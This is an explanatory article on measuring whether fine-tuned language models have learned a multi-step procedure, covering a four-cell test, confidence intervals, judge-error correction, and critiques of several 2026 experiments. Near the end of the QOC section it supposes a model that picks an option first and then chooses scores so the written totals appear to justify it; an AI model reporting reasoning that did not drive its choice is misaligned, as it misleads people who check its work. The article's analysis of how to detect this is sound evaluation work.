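# Measuring whether fine-tuned models have learned a multi-step procedure or only follow prompts

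## What it means to have learned a procedure, and the basic test

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned in training. The two main ways to make such a model work through a task in stages are to write an instruction into its input and to train it further on examples of the staged work. If a model trained on such examples later goes through the stages, that alone doesn't show that it learned to do so from them. Something in its input may still be prompting it, or it may have already worked that way before the further training.

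A developer might want a model to diagnose faults in computer systems, such as a web server that slows down every afternoon. The model could immediately answer that the server needs more memory, but the developer would prefer that it first list several explanations (a scheduled backup, a rush of visitors, a memory leak), test each against the server's logs, and then name a cause. This is a procedure, meaning an ordered set of steps in which later steps should use the results of earlier ones. A model that never tested its explanations, or tested them only after naming a cause, would produce much of the same text without following the procedure.

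The developer collects demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the procedure from start to finish, and fine-tunes the model on them, which means continuing an existing model's training on new material. Researchers often say loosely that a model has "internalised" a procedure. Strictly defined, this means that the model carries out the procedure without the instruction, on new tasks, because of what the training changed in it. Each of these three conditions needs its own evidence.

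The answer matters because people mostly use a model without the prompt it was trained with. A user types a question about a slow server and does not ask for competing explanations. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how seldom guidance reaches a model in practice. Of the 3,352,057 records of AI agents at work collected for the paper, 108,514, or 3.2%, showed the agent loading a skill (a written package of guidance for a type of task) and then acting. That figure covers only one kind of guidance, and it does not show how often the guidance would have helped. Still, a procedure that a model follows only on request would probably be missing from most ordinary use. It would also be missing for anyone who checks the model's conclusions by reading its tests.

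### Training on demonstrations, with and without the instruction

Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to predict the next token. The training program gives the model a task and the demonstration up to some token, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this for every token that the model itself should write. Text from the user or from tools, such as the server's logs, usually serves only as context and does not count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

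This objective doesn't refer to steps or their purpose. The loss falls whenever the model's text becomes more like the demonstrations. The model may learn the procedure, but it may also learn a heading such as "Possible causes", a typical length, or a habit of writing three bullet points before the last paragraph. Any of these makes the next token easier to predict.

The developer also has to choose what to include in the input during training. If every demonstration begins with a sentence asking for several explanations and a test of each, the model learns what to write when that sentence is present, and its behaviour without the sentence is hard to predict. If the developer deletes the sentence and keeps the rest, the model learns to write the same text in response to the task alone. This is called context distillation, which means training a model to reproduce what a model produced with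 certain guidance in its input, but without including that guidance in the training input.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the term for a simpler purpose. They had a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and they wanted its effect without the room it took up in the model's limited input. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would not do the same job. Their illustration is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its input expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists are common, and does not expect a fresh text to open with 64. To get the first effect into the parameters they minimised

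L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The loss reaches zero when the new model, without the prompt, predicts text exactly as the old one did with it.

Askell and colleagues put the prompt in front of text samples, half of them general training text and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran their largest model (52 billion parameters) on these samples, stored its 50 most probable next tokens at each position, and trained models of every size to match those predictions. On many of the evaluations, though not all, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. Contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which Askell and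 colleagues read as weak evidence of some loss. The distilled behavior was a manner of speaking, which has no steps to count. The contractors also never saw the original model without a prompt, because it would probably not have kept to the dialogue format, so their ratings provide no baseline for measuring what the training added.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to reasoning. They use a teacher and a student, which are usually two copies of one model. The teacher receives detailed instructions and writes out intermediate work, called a scratch-pad, followed by a final answer. A function called the answer extractor selects some part of this output, and the student is trained to reproduce that part from a minimal prompt. The student learns to write out the intermediate work if the extractor keeps everything, and to give the answer without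 it if the extractor keeps only the final answer.

In an experiment on addition, Snell and colleagues trained a student model to produce only the final answer. The teacher was a small model, T5-small, that had learned from 500 worked additions and scored 93% on eight-digit sums when it used its scratch-pad. Before distillation, the student could answer none of these sums directly. Afterwards, it answered about 95% of them without writing any steps. Snell and colleagues describe this as internalising step-by-step reasoning, which is accurate in their sense of the term. By the definition above, it is close to the opposite, because the student reaches the right answers without the steps. Readers who see "internalise" in an abstract therefore have to check whether the model learned to perform the steps or to do without them.

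A common way to teach a model a procedure today keeps the steps in the training data. A model writes demonstrations with guidance in its input, and the developer discards the failed attempts, deletes the guidance and trains the same model on what is left. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, class this as a form of context distillation and count the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a chat model from Meta, among its uses. They also found a side effect in models of 4 and 9 billion parameters trained this way on household, shopping and puzzle tasks. The models referred to the deleted guidance in 12.2% to 46.0% of their test runs, although it was no longer in their input. They had learned the wording of the demonstrations along with the useful behaviour, which is a reason to distrust any count that relies on wording alone.

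### The four cells

The basic test compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, here called untrained although it has had other training. The tester gives both models the same tasks with and without the instruction. This produces four cells, one for each combination of model and input, and the tester counts the runs in each cell in which the step occurs.

The unprompted rate, U, is the share of runs with the step when nothing in the input asks for it. The prompted rate, P, is the share when the input does ask. With a subscript 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the fine-tuned one:

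- training gain = U₁ − U₀
- instruction gap = P − U, which is P₀ − U₀ before fine-tuning and P₁ − U₁ after it

The numbers in the table are invented. The developer runs each cell 200 times on faults that do not appear in the demonstrations. A run counts as exploring if its text includes at least two explanations and describes a check of each.

| Invented data | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Instruction gap |
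|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24 of 200 (12%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 63 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 130 of 200 (65%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 15 points |

The training gain is 65 − 12 = 53 percentage points, and the instruction gap falls from 63 points to 15. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a model that has internalised exploring. Seeing this pattern requires all four cells. From the fine-tuned model's 65% alone, the developer could not tell how much of the behaviour was there before training. The fine-tuned model's two rates together show that its exploring hardly depends on the instruction, but the same would be true of a model that had always explored this way.

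The untrained model reached 75% when instructed to explore, so it could already explore but rarely did so unasked. Fine-tuning therefore changed its default behavior more than it added an ability. If that figure had been 15%, the same 130 runs would be evidence that the model had learned something it could not do before, or at least could not do when given that instruction.

A fall in the instruction gap is weaker evidence than a training gain, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear:

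(P₀ − U₀) − (P₁ − U₁) = (U₁ − U₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

The fall in the gap equals the training gain minus the rise in the prompted rate, which in the example is 53 − 5 = 48 points. But the gap also shrinks when the prompted rate drops. Suppose the fine-tuned model had explored in 20% of runs without the instruction and 25% with it. Its instruction gap would be 5 points, smaller than the 15 in the table, and a careless report might present the model as nearly independent of prompting. But the training gain would be only 8 points, and the model would have mostly stopped following the instruction.

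Snell and colleagues used earlier versions of both measures. For each of ten language tasks, they compared the improvement from adding explanations to the prompt (the in-context margin) with the improvement from distilling those explanations into the model (the distillation margin). The two correlated at 0.75. Training therefore tended to help most on the tasks where the explanations themselves helped, which is consistent with the effect having moved from the prompt into the parameters. In a related experiment, they distilled whole task instructions and measured how much the model's output overlapped with reference answers. The model scored 43.4 with the instructions, 9.0 without them, and 34.7 without them after distillation, so training recovered about 75% of the improvement from the instructions. The same ratio in the invented example is 84%, or 53 out of 63 points. However, their margins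 compare scores, and a score can rise without the model carrying out any step. They also don't report a score for the distilled model with the instructions put back, so one of the four cells is empty.

Each rate comes from a finite number of runs and needs an interval. A good choice for a proportion is the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion p in n runs is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

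with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 130 of 200 it runs from about 58% to 71%. For the untrained model's 24 of 200 it runs from about 8% to 17%, and the two are so far apart that chance is not a serious explanation of the training gain. (A standard way of combining the two intervals puts the gain itself between about 44 and 60 points.) The more familiar textbook interval, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, behaves badly near zero, which is where unprompted rates often lie before training. If the untrained model had explored in 0 of 200 runs, the textbook interval would have no width at all, while the Wilson interval would extend to 1.9%.

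Both formulas assume independent runs. Running 200 different faults once each comes close to meeting this assumption, but running 20 faults ten times each may not, because a model tends to treat the same fault the same way. In the worst case, all ten runs on each fault agree, so the developer effectively has a result of 13 out of 20, and the interval widens to between 43% and 82%. This problem is worth checking for in papers that report thousands of runs over a few dozen tasks.

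Both models should also get the same tasks, sampling settings and length limit, since a model that runs out of room cannot explore. Prompts without the instruction should not hint at the procedure in other ways. A question that ends "what could be causing this?" already invites more than one explanation, and a leftover phrase from the training prompt can act as a trigger. The training gain measures the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, and training on any long, careful answers might make a model list more alternatives, whether or not those answers followed the procedure. A third model, fine-tuned on demonstrations of similar length and quality that go straight to a conclusion, would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of training on long, careful answers.

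### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Four cells of 200 runs make 800 transcripts, and few teams want to read them all. The counting usually falls to a judge, a language model that labels each run. Judges make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of exploring runs that the judge labels as exploring, and specificity is the share of non-exploring runs that it labels as not exploring. The observed rate is then a mixture of real cases that the judge caught and false ones that it let in:

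observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for language-model judges. If the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the fine-tuned model's observed 65% becomes 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. The untrained model's 12% becomes 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8%. The training gain rises from 53 points to about 62. Even when the same judge scores both models, its errors shrink every difference between them by the factor in the denominator, here 0.85.

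The judge overstated the low rate and understated the high one, and Lee and colleagues show that this pattern is general. The error changes direction at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is one third for this judge. For a laxer judge with a specificity of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90, the switch comes at 75%, so that judge would overstate every true rate below 75%. The overstatement is largest when the behaviour is rare. A model that never explores would still show a rate of 5% under the judge with specificity 0.95, so a small unprompted rate in an untrained model can consist entirely of false positives. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* also shows that the estimator fails if the judge approves exploring and non-exploring runs equally often, because its denominator is then zero and the labels contain no information about the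 true rate.

Error rates like the invented ones occur in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from two reviewers were similar. Against 164 labelled pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 (61 of 70) and a specificity of 0.968 (91 of 94). Judging whether a run contains a genuine test of an explanation seems harder than judging whether two comments are similar, so 0.90 and 0.95 may be somewhat high for exploring.

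Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, so they add uncertainty. If people had labelled 100 exploring and 100 non-exploring runs to estimate them, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the corrected 71% would run from about 61% to 81%. It would be 19 points wide, compared with 13 for the Wilson interval. More test runs would narrow it only up to a point, because the uncertainty from the human-labelled runs would remain.

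The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the estimate can be when this assumption fails. In one comparison, Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from a standard benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but applying one shared correction to both models gave an estimate of 33 points in Qwen's favour, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, a measure of quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality looked tolerable for both, but the shared correction still reported a difference of 9 points.

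The four-cell test looks vulnerable to this. A fine-tuned model writes in the style of its demonstrations, and a run that uses phrases of exploration without exploring can fool a judge. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the untrained model's runs but only 0.60 on the fine-tuned model's. The observed 65% then corresponds to a true rate of 50%, and the training gain is about 42 points instead of the 62 given by the shared correction. The remedy is to have people label a sample from every cell and to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals. When those figures are poor or differ widely, Fiedler advises weakening the claim and not picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

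### What a correct count leaves open

Even if 71% is correct, it measures only how often the text names two explanations and describes a check of each. Five things about the procedure remain unknown.

The steps may come in the wrong order. A model can conclude that the server needs more memory, then mention the backup and the visitors, and then describe checks that rule them out. The developer's criterion accepts that run, although the checks came too late to inform the conclusion. This is the easiest of the five problems to fix, since a judge already marking the text can also record where the first conclusion appears.

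A response can contain every step of a procedure and still do the steps badly. It may give "the server is short of memory" and "a process is using too much memory" as two explanations when they are nearly the same, or cite a log entry that does not exist as a check. Some training methods directly reward the form of a response. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding their output on about 30,000 mathematical problems. Each copy had a different instruction, such as to plan first or to recall relevant knowledge first. Half of the reward was for the correct answer, and half was for having a section with the right label followed by an answer, whatever the section contained. Counting labelled plans in such a model's responses would mostly measure how well the format reward had worked.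 Taveekitworachai and colleagues also used a language model to classify what the responses actually did.

Showing that the steps affect the conclusion is harder, and a better task score is not enough. In the same experiment, all five trained copies beat the original model's average score of 40.6%. The best, at 47.6%, had trained under an instruction to use examples that did not exist. The copy trained under the planning instruction reached 45.6%. Since all five copies improved, the reward for correct answers could account for much of the gain, and the planning copy's score does not establish that its plans helped. Accuracy can also be high with no steps, as in the addition experiment of Snell and colleagues. The developer can test the steps' effect more directly by altering the logs so that the backup no longer coincides with the slowdown, letting the model run its check again, and seeing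 whether the conclusion changes.

The range of tasks also matters. If all the demonstrations concern server faults, the model may have learned to list explanations whenever it reads about servers, and new server faults will not expose this. Snell and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained a model to perform one of four classification tasks according to an index number in its input. They tested it with the right number and with a wrong one. At first, each number always came with the same kind of text in training. The model then performed the task that suited the text with 68% accuracy under the right number and 61% under the wrong one, so it had largely learned to go by the text and ignore the number. After training that mixed the texts across the numbers, the figures were 70% and 16%. Testing only with the right numbers would have shown almost no difference between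 the two models. For exploring, the equivalent precaution is to test on material unlike the demonstrations, such as a drop in a shop's sales or a patient's rash, and to report those rates separately.

Last, a procedure is useful only where the task calls for it. A user who asks which time zone the server's clock uses does not need three hypotheses. Training can make a model overapply a habit, as Liu, Ai and colleagues found with skills. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on records from which they had removed the loading of general-purpose skills, then gave it 228 tasks that depended on a specialised skill it could still load. The untrained model called for a skill in 50.0% of these tasks and the fine-tuned one in 13.2%. A high unprompted rate cannot reveal this kind of failure, because a model that explores every question would score 100%. The developer also needs a second set of tasks on which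 exploring is pointless and a low rate is better.

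## Staged reasoning tested without naming the stages

Two experiments published in 2026 have a setup close to that of the four-cell test. Both fine-tune models on demonstrations that follow a fixed sequence of stages, then test them on new questions, apparently without asking for the stages. The social reasoning experiment measured only whether the answers improved. The decision-making experiment also checked the models' working, and found that the smallest model wrote out the whole procedure but got 96% of the totals wrong.

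### Perception, situation and norm

*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, presented at the COLM 2026 conference, concerns questions about what people in a picture mean or want. CoCoT prompts a vision-language model to answer these questions in three stages. In the perception stage, the model describes only what is visible, not anyone's thoughts or feelings. In the situation stage, it uses that description to work out what is going on. In the norm stage, it picks the answer that makes the most social sense in that situation.

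One question shows a picture of a cluttered counter, and a speaker asks whether someone is planning to open a grocery store there. In the staged answer, the model notes the clutter, interprets the remark as an indirect request to tidy up, and picks the option in which the speaker wants the counter organised. An ordinary step-by-step answer to the same question was an option about a storage bin that was not in the picture.

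The CoCoT researchers fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on staged answers that a stronger model wrote to questions from two benchmarks, VAGUE and M³CoT. VAGUE has 1,677 ambiguous remarks, each with a picture and four possible meanings, split into 1,173 for training, 251 for validation and 253 for testing. M³CoT is a broader set of picture questions, from which the researchers took the social ones, with 2,523 for training, 118 for validation and 993 for testing. They trained each model separately on each benchmark, which gave four fine-tuned models. They used QLoRA, which compresses the original parameters, leaves them fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Each run made three passes over the data and took two to three hours on one graphics card.

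The researchers also used a program to reject any demonstration whose perception stage contained a listed term such as "wants", "angry" or "in order to". The stronger model had up to three attempts to produce a valid answer. On VAGUE, 79.4% of the demonstrations passed at the first attempt. Over half of the first-attempt rejections were for these terms, so even the stronger model often mixed what it saw with what it inferred. Keeping the stages apart is evidently a large part of the difficulty, and a 7B model could easily learn the three labels without learning to do this.

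During testing, the fine-tuned models received the standard task prompt, which did not mention perception, situation or norm. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, alongside that of the untrained models with and without the staged prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained, standard prompt | Untrained, staged prompt | Fine-tuned, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, VAGUE | 49.73 | 54.65 | 52.53 |
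| Qwen2.5-VL, VAGUE | 38.52 | 44.42 | 43.12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, M³CoT | 48.0 | 50.00 | 49.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, M³CoT | 56.54 | 54.78 | 58.8 |

Subtracting the scores shows that fine-tuning added 2.8, 4.6, 1.7 and 2.3 points. The researchers report each of the two VAGUE gains as one point higher than their scores imply, and in their abstract they report improvements of 5–6%, more than any of the four differences.

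*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* concludes from these gains that the models internalise the reasoning structure and are not merely following formatting instructions. It is fair to rule out formatting instructions, since the test prompt didn't tell the models to follow the stages, but showing that they internalised the structure requires evidence other than accuracy.

The gains are also uncertain. With 253 test questions, the 95% interval around a difference between two such scores extends almost 9 points either way, and with 993 questions it extends about 4.4. All four gains are within these margins. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison could give a narrower interval, but that requires knowing how many answers changed. All four gains are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real improvement.

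The VAGUE scores from before and after training may also come from different questions. The untrained models' scores are identical to the ones the researchers report for all 1,677 questions, and they don't fit a single run on the 253-question test set, because 49.73% of 253 is 125.8, which is not a whole number of correct answers. An appendix also puts the number of VAGUE demonstrations used in training at 1,677, the size of the whole benchmark. That may be a loose description of everything the researchers generated, but if it is literally true, the models trained on the test questions.

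### What the missing count and the missing control leave open

The researchers report the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but not how often their outputs contained the three stages. A model's accuracy could have been the same whether it wrote all three stages before choosing a letter, wrote an ordinary explanation, or wrote only the letter. If it wrote only the letter, training would have produced something like the addition model of Snell and colleagues, which got the sums right without writing any steps. That might be useful, but a user would have no written steps to check for where the model misread a picture.

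The researchers already had a program that checked the perception stage of the demonstrations, and they could easily have run it on the test outputs to get a first count. The program is crude (it would reject "a man trying to open a door", for example), so people or a judge would have to check whether the situation stage built on the perception stage. The untrained models would need the same count, since they may well describe a picture before interpreting it.

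The researchers' prompting experiments show why accuracy is a poor substitute for this count. They gave GPT-4o the perception stage alone, then added the situation stage, and then the norm stage. On VAGUE, its accuracy rose from 61.6% with no stages to 63.5%, 65.5% and 67.4%. On MoMentS, a benchmark of questions about people in videos, it fell from 70.7% to 68.5% and 66.4%, then rose to 72.3% with all three stages. A model that had learned only the first two stages could therefore score higher than before on VAGUE and lower on MoMentS.

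The experiment also lacks a control model trained on the same questions with unstaged answers. Training on a thousand benchmark questions can teach a model more than a procedure. The model also learns how the answer options are written, and perhaps that an option naming something absent from the picture is usually wrong. It learns from the judgements of the stronger model that wrote the demonstrations, too. Any of this could raise accuracy by a few points.

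On M³CoT, the staged prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.8 points before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on staged answers raised it by 2.3. If the stages helped, it is odd that asking for them did harm. The model may have carried out the stages badly at first and learned from the demonstrations to do them well. Or the stages may have contributed nothing, and the model benefited from practice on similar questions. A control model fine-tuned on answers without stages would help to separate these explanations. If it improved as much as the staged model, the stages would have added nothing measurable to accuracy.

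Neither addition would replace the other. Comparing the staged model with the control would show whether training on staged answers improved the model's answers, and counting stages would show how often they occurred at test. The researchers acknowledge that a model may write the stages to justify an answer it would have given anyway, a problem that applies to prompted models too.

### Choosing by weighted totals

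Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, trained models on a procedure with steps that are easier to check. Question-Option-Criteria, or QOC, comes from research on how designers record the reasons for their choices. The model states the question, lists the options and the criteria for judging them, gives each criterion a weight, and scores every option on every criterion. It then multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each option and recommends the option with the highest total. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, write the total for option k as

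S(o_k) = Σ_j w_j · e(k, j)

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, up to 100, and e(k, j) is the score of option k on that criterion, from 0 to 100.

Suppose the developer with the slow server must choose a remedy before the cause is certain. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Likely effect (weight 50) | Low cost (weight 30) | Speed (weight 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add memory | 80 | 40 | 50 | 6,200 |
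| Move the backup to the night | 60 | 90 | 70 | 7,100 |
| Repair the memory leak | 90 | 50 | 30 | 6,600 |

The total for moving the backup is 50 × 60 + 30 × 90 + 20 × 70, or 3,000 + 2,700 + 1,400 = 7,100. This option wins despite having the lowest score on the most important criterion, because it is cheap and quick. If the model gets one digit wrong and writes 1,700 for 30 × 90, the total drops to 6,100, this option comes last, and the model recommends repairing the leak, though the table looks just as orderly. Some other errors would not change the recommendation, such as a total for adding memory that is 100 too low.

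To make the demonstrations, Jansen had Qwen3.5-27B generate decision tasks from several fields and work through them under a QOC prompt. Jansen put each record of the procedure in the thinking block, where a model writes its reasoning before answering, and used a fuller explanation of the result as the answer. Jansen then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of five sizes, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on these demonstrations and tested them on 100 questions, each with background information.

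Jansen then checked the models' arithmetic, counting a case as fully correct if every calculation was right and the model recommended the option with the highest total. Separately, Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 judged each fine-tuned model's answers against those of the untrained model of the same size.

| Model size | Cases fully correct, of 100 | Option totals correct | Fine-tuned answer preferred, of 100 |
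|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 2 | 19 of 507 (3.7%) | 98 |
| 2B | 15 | 298 of 469 (63.5%) | 87 |
| 4B | 65 | 449 of 505 (88.9%) | 82 |
| 9B | 87 | 474 of 487 (97.3%) | 79 |
| 27B | 95 | 490 of 495 (99.0%) | 61 |

### Producing the form and carrying out the step

Every model laid out about five options per case and gave a total for each, for roughly 500 totals over the 100 cases. But only 19 of the smallest model's 507 totals were correct.

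A model produces the form of a stage when its text has the right parts in the right order, such as a list of criteria, a number beside each one, and a line presented as a sum. It carries out the stage when the content of each part follows from the earlier parts as the procedure requires. A judge that checked only whether options, weights, scores and a total were present would probably give the 0.8B model a rate near 100%, which would make it appear to have learned QOC about as well as the 27B model.

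This outcome is unsurprising given the training objective. The digits of the totals are a small part of a QOC record, so a model can get much better at predicting the whole record and still be unable to multiply and add reliably.

The jump from 15 correct cases at 2B to 65 at 4B looks more sudden than the underlying improvement. A case with five options needs five correct totals. If errors were independent, the 2B model, which got 63.5% of totals right, would complete about 10 cases in 100 without an error, and the 4B model, which got 88.9% right, would complete about 56. Jansen's counts are somewhat higher than this at both sizes, and almost match the prediction at 9B and 27B. Small errors compounding over several steps can therefore account for most of the pattern, and the results give no reason to think the ability to learn the procedure appears suddenly at 4 billion parameters. With only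 100 cases, the difference between 87 at 9B and 95 at 27B could also be partly chance.

The 0.8B model got the arithmetic right in only 2 cases, yet the judge gave it the largest advantage over its untrained counterpart. The 27B model got 95 right and had the smallest advantage. Jansen suggests, plausibly, that fine-tuning helps most where the untrained model is weak, but that doesn't show that QOC was responsible. Every model learned from answers written by the untrained 27B model, so the smaller ones may have improved by imitating a better writer. The 27B model had only its own answers to learn from, and the judge preferred its fine-tuned version 61 times in 100.

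Comparisons between model sizes support this reading. The judge preferred the fine-tuned 0.8B model to the untrained 2B model in 71 of 100 cases, although almost none of the smaller model's totals were correct. When Jansen combined all the comparisons into one ranking, the fine-tuned 4B and 9B models both scored 6.09, with wide intervals, although the 9B model had 22 more fully correct cases. However, the judge saw only the final answers and could prefer a clear explanation of a badly calculated choice. A control trained on the same final answers, with the QOC records removed, would show how much of the preference depended on the procedure, but Jansen's experiment did not include one.

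Jansen describes each test item as a question with its context but does not print the prompt, so it is less clear than in the CoCoT experiment what instructions the models received. If the question and context were the whole input, the five option totals per case are good evidence that the fine-tuned models produced the procedure's form unprompted. If the input also contained a fixed instruction carried over from training, the counts would be weak evidence of what the models do without it. Jansen also did not count QOC steps in the untrained models' outputs. Those models would probably not often write out weighted totals for every option unasked, but they may well list options and compare them on cost or risk, so it is unknown how much training increased those steps.

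For the smallest models, Jansen proposes a simpler version of the training, in which the model reports the winning option without the fuller explanation. This would not address the failure in the table, because the simpler version contains the same products and sums. The fine-tuned model does this arithmetic itself and can get it wrong. Giving the arithmetic to a program would address the failure, and Jansen's earlier work did something close to that. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025), the language model supplies options, weights and scores, while the logic of the process stays deterministic.

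Even when the sums are correct, the scores depend on the model's judgement. Jansen and Verdot applied QOC to 102 past proposals from a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that decides by online vote. Using the same method, GPT-4-mini accepted 76, GPT-5-mini 40 and GPT-5 27. A fixed formula combined the scores, so the models must have differed mainly in how they judged the proposals. The check that found 95 correct cases at 27B would not detect a poor choice of criteria or an unreasonable score.

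It would also miss a model that settled on an option early and then chose scores to make that option win. The arithmetic could all be correct, and the recommendation would match the highest total. A tester could look for this by stopping the model after it has written its scores, changing one of them, and letting it continue. In the server example, lowering the cost score from 90 to 60 for moving the backup reduces that option's total to 6,200 and puts repairing the leak first. If the model still recommended moving the backup, it would be writing the totals without using them to choose.

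## Agents trained with written guidance and tested without it

An agent is a language model that works on a task in rounds. In each round it writes reasoning, takes an action such as running a command or clicking a button, and receives the result. Researchers call the full record of one task a trajectory. Steps should be easier to count in a trajectory than in a single answer, because a trajectory includes every action. If an agent claims to have compared the backup times with the slowdown, the trajectory shows whether it opened the backup schedule.

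Four groups published experiments in 2026 in which they trained agents with written guidance and tested them without it. They measured whether the agents completed their tasks, mentioned the missing guidance or tried to load it, but not how many of the prescribed steps the agents followed. Unlike the CoCoT and QOC experiments, several of these experiments include control models that can partly separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of training in general.

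### Skills and the usual way to train them in

A skill is written guidance, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an agent loads into its input when a task requires it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code use skills. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses them in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, where a typical task is to put a clean plate on a table. One short skill gives a fixed order for cleaning tasks: find the object and take it, clean it at the sink, go to the destination, and put the object down. Another, meant for every kind of task, is to search each likely surface or container once before returning to any of them.

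Completing a task is better evidence of the first of these skills than of the second. An agent must find, take and clean a plate before it can leave it clean on the table, so success shows that it carried out those steps, whether it learned them from the skill or by trial and error. The agent doesn't have to search each place only once, however, and may still find the plate in time if it keeps going back to the same drawer. The share of trajectories without needless returns, which can be calculated from the action log, would measure how far the agent follows this rule.

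Written skills take up room in a model's input, and a system that selects them automatically can select the wrong one. Developers therefore try to train the guidance into the model, usually through a form of context distillation. The model attempts tasks with the skill in its input, then trains on its successful trajectories with the skill deleted. SELF-ALIGN, an earlier method, gave LLaMA a list of principles while it wrote answers and removed the list when training it on those answers.

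Liu, He and colleagues write the loss for one trajectory in a way that makes the deletion easy to see. Slightly simplified, it is

L(θ; c) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ( y_t | c, earlier tokens )

where y_t are the T tokens that the agent wrote and c is everything else in its input. In one version c includes the skill, and in the other it does not. The tokens to predict are the same in both. Deleting the skill therefore changes what the model can see during training and leaves in place every sentence it wrote while looking at the skill.

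### Withdrawing skills during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a task several times, a program rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the choices in those attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward for the group of attempts at that task, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58.

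Lu and colleagues begin this training with all the skill files in the input and end it with none. The largest number of files allowed at stage s is

M(s) = ⌈ N × (S − s) / (S − 1) ⌉

where N is the number of files, S is the number of stages, and the brackets mean rounding up. ALFWorld had six files and three stages, so the budget was six, then three, then zero.

Every ten training steps, the program measures the model's success rate on each file's own validation tasks, once with the current skills in the input and once with none, and subtracts the second rate from the first. It discards files for which the difference is zero or negative and keeps the highest-ranked of the rest, up to the budget. The differences were small early in training, when the model had not yet learned to use the files. They then grew, and later shrank towards zero as the program removed the files.

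Lu and colleagues trained vision-language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-VL family for up to 180 steps. To save tokens, they gave the models the skills and the history of each task as a compressed image. The closest baseline is AgentOCR, which uses the same image format and reinforcement learning but no skills. Besides ALFWorld, they tested on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and on seven sets of questions that the agent answers with a search engine. The table gives success rates as percentages. Of the methods in it, only SkillRL kept skills in the agent's input at test.

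| Tasks and model size | AgentOCR | GRPO | SKILL0 | SkillRL, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 3B | 78.2 | 79.9 | 87.9 | 82.4 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 81.2 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| Search, 3B | 34.2 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 38.9 |
| Search, 7B | 40.1 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| WebShop, 3B | 56.3 | – | 66.4 | – |
| WebShop, 7B | 59.3 | – | 74.2 | – |

The search averages are misleading because nearly all of the gain over AgentOCR comes from one of the seven sets, Bamboogle, where success rose from 24.0% to 63.7% at 3B and from 36.8% to 66.9% at 7B. On the other six sets, the average gain was about one point at 3B and zero at 7B. The WebShop test had only 128 tasks, so the 95% interval around a difference extends 11 or 12 points either way. The 15-point gain at 7B is larger than that margin, but the 10-point gain at 3B is not.

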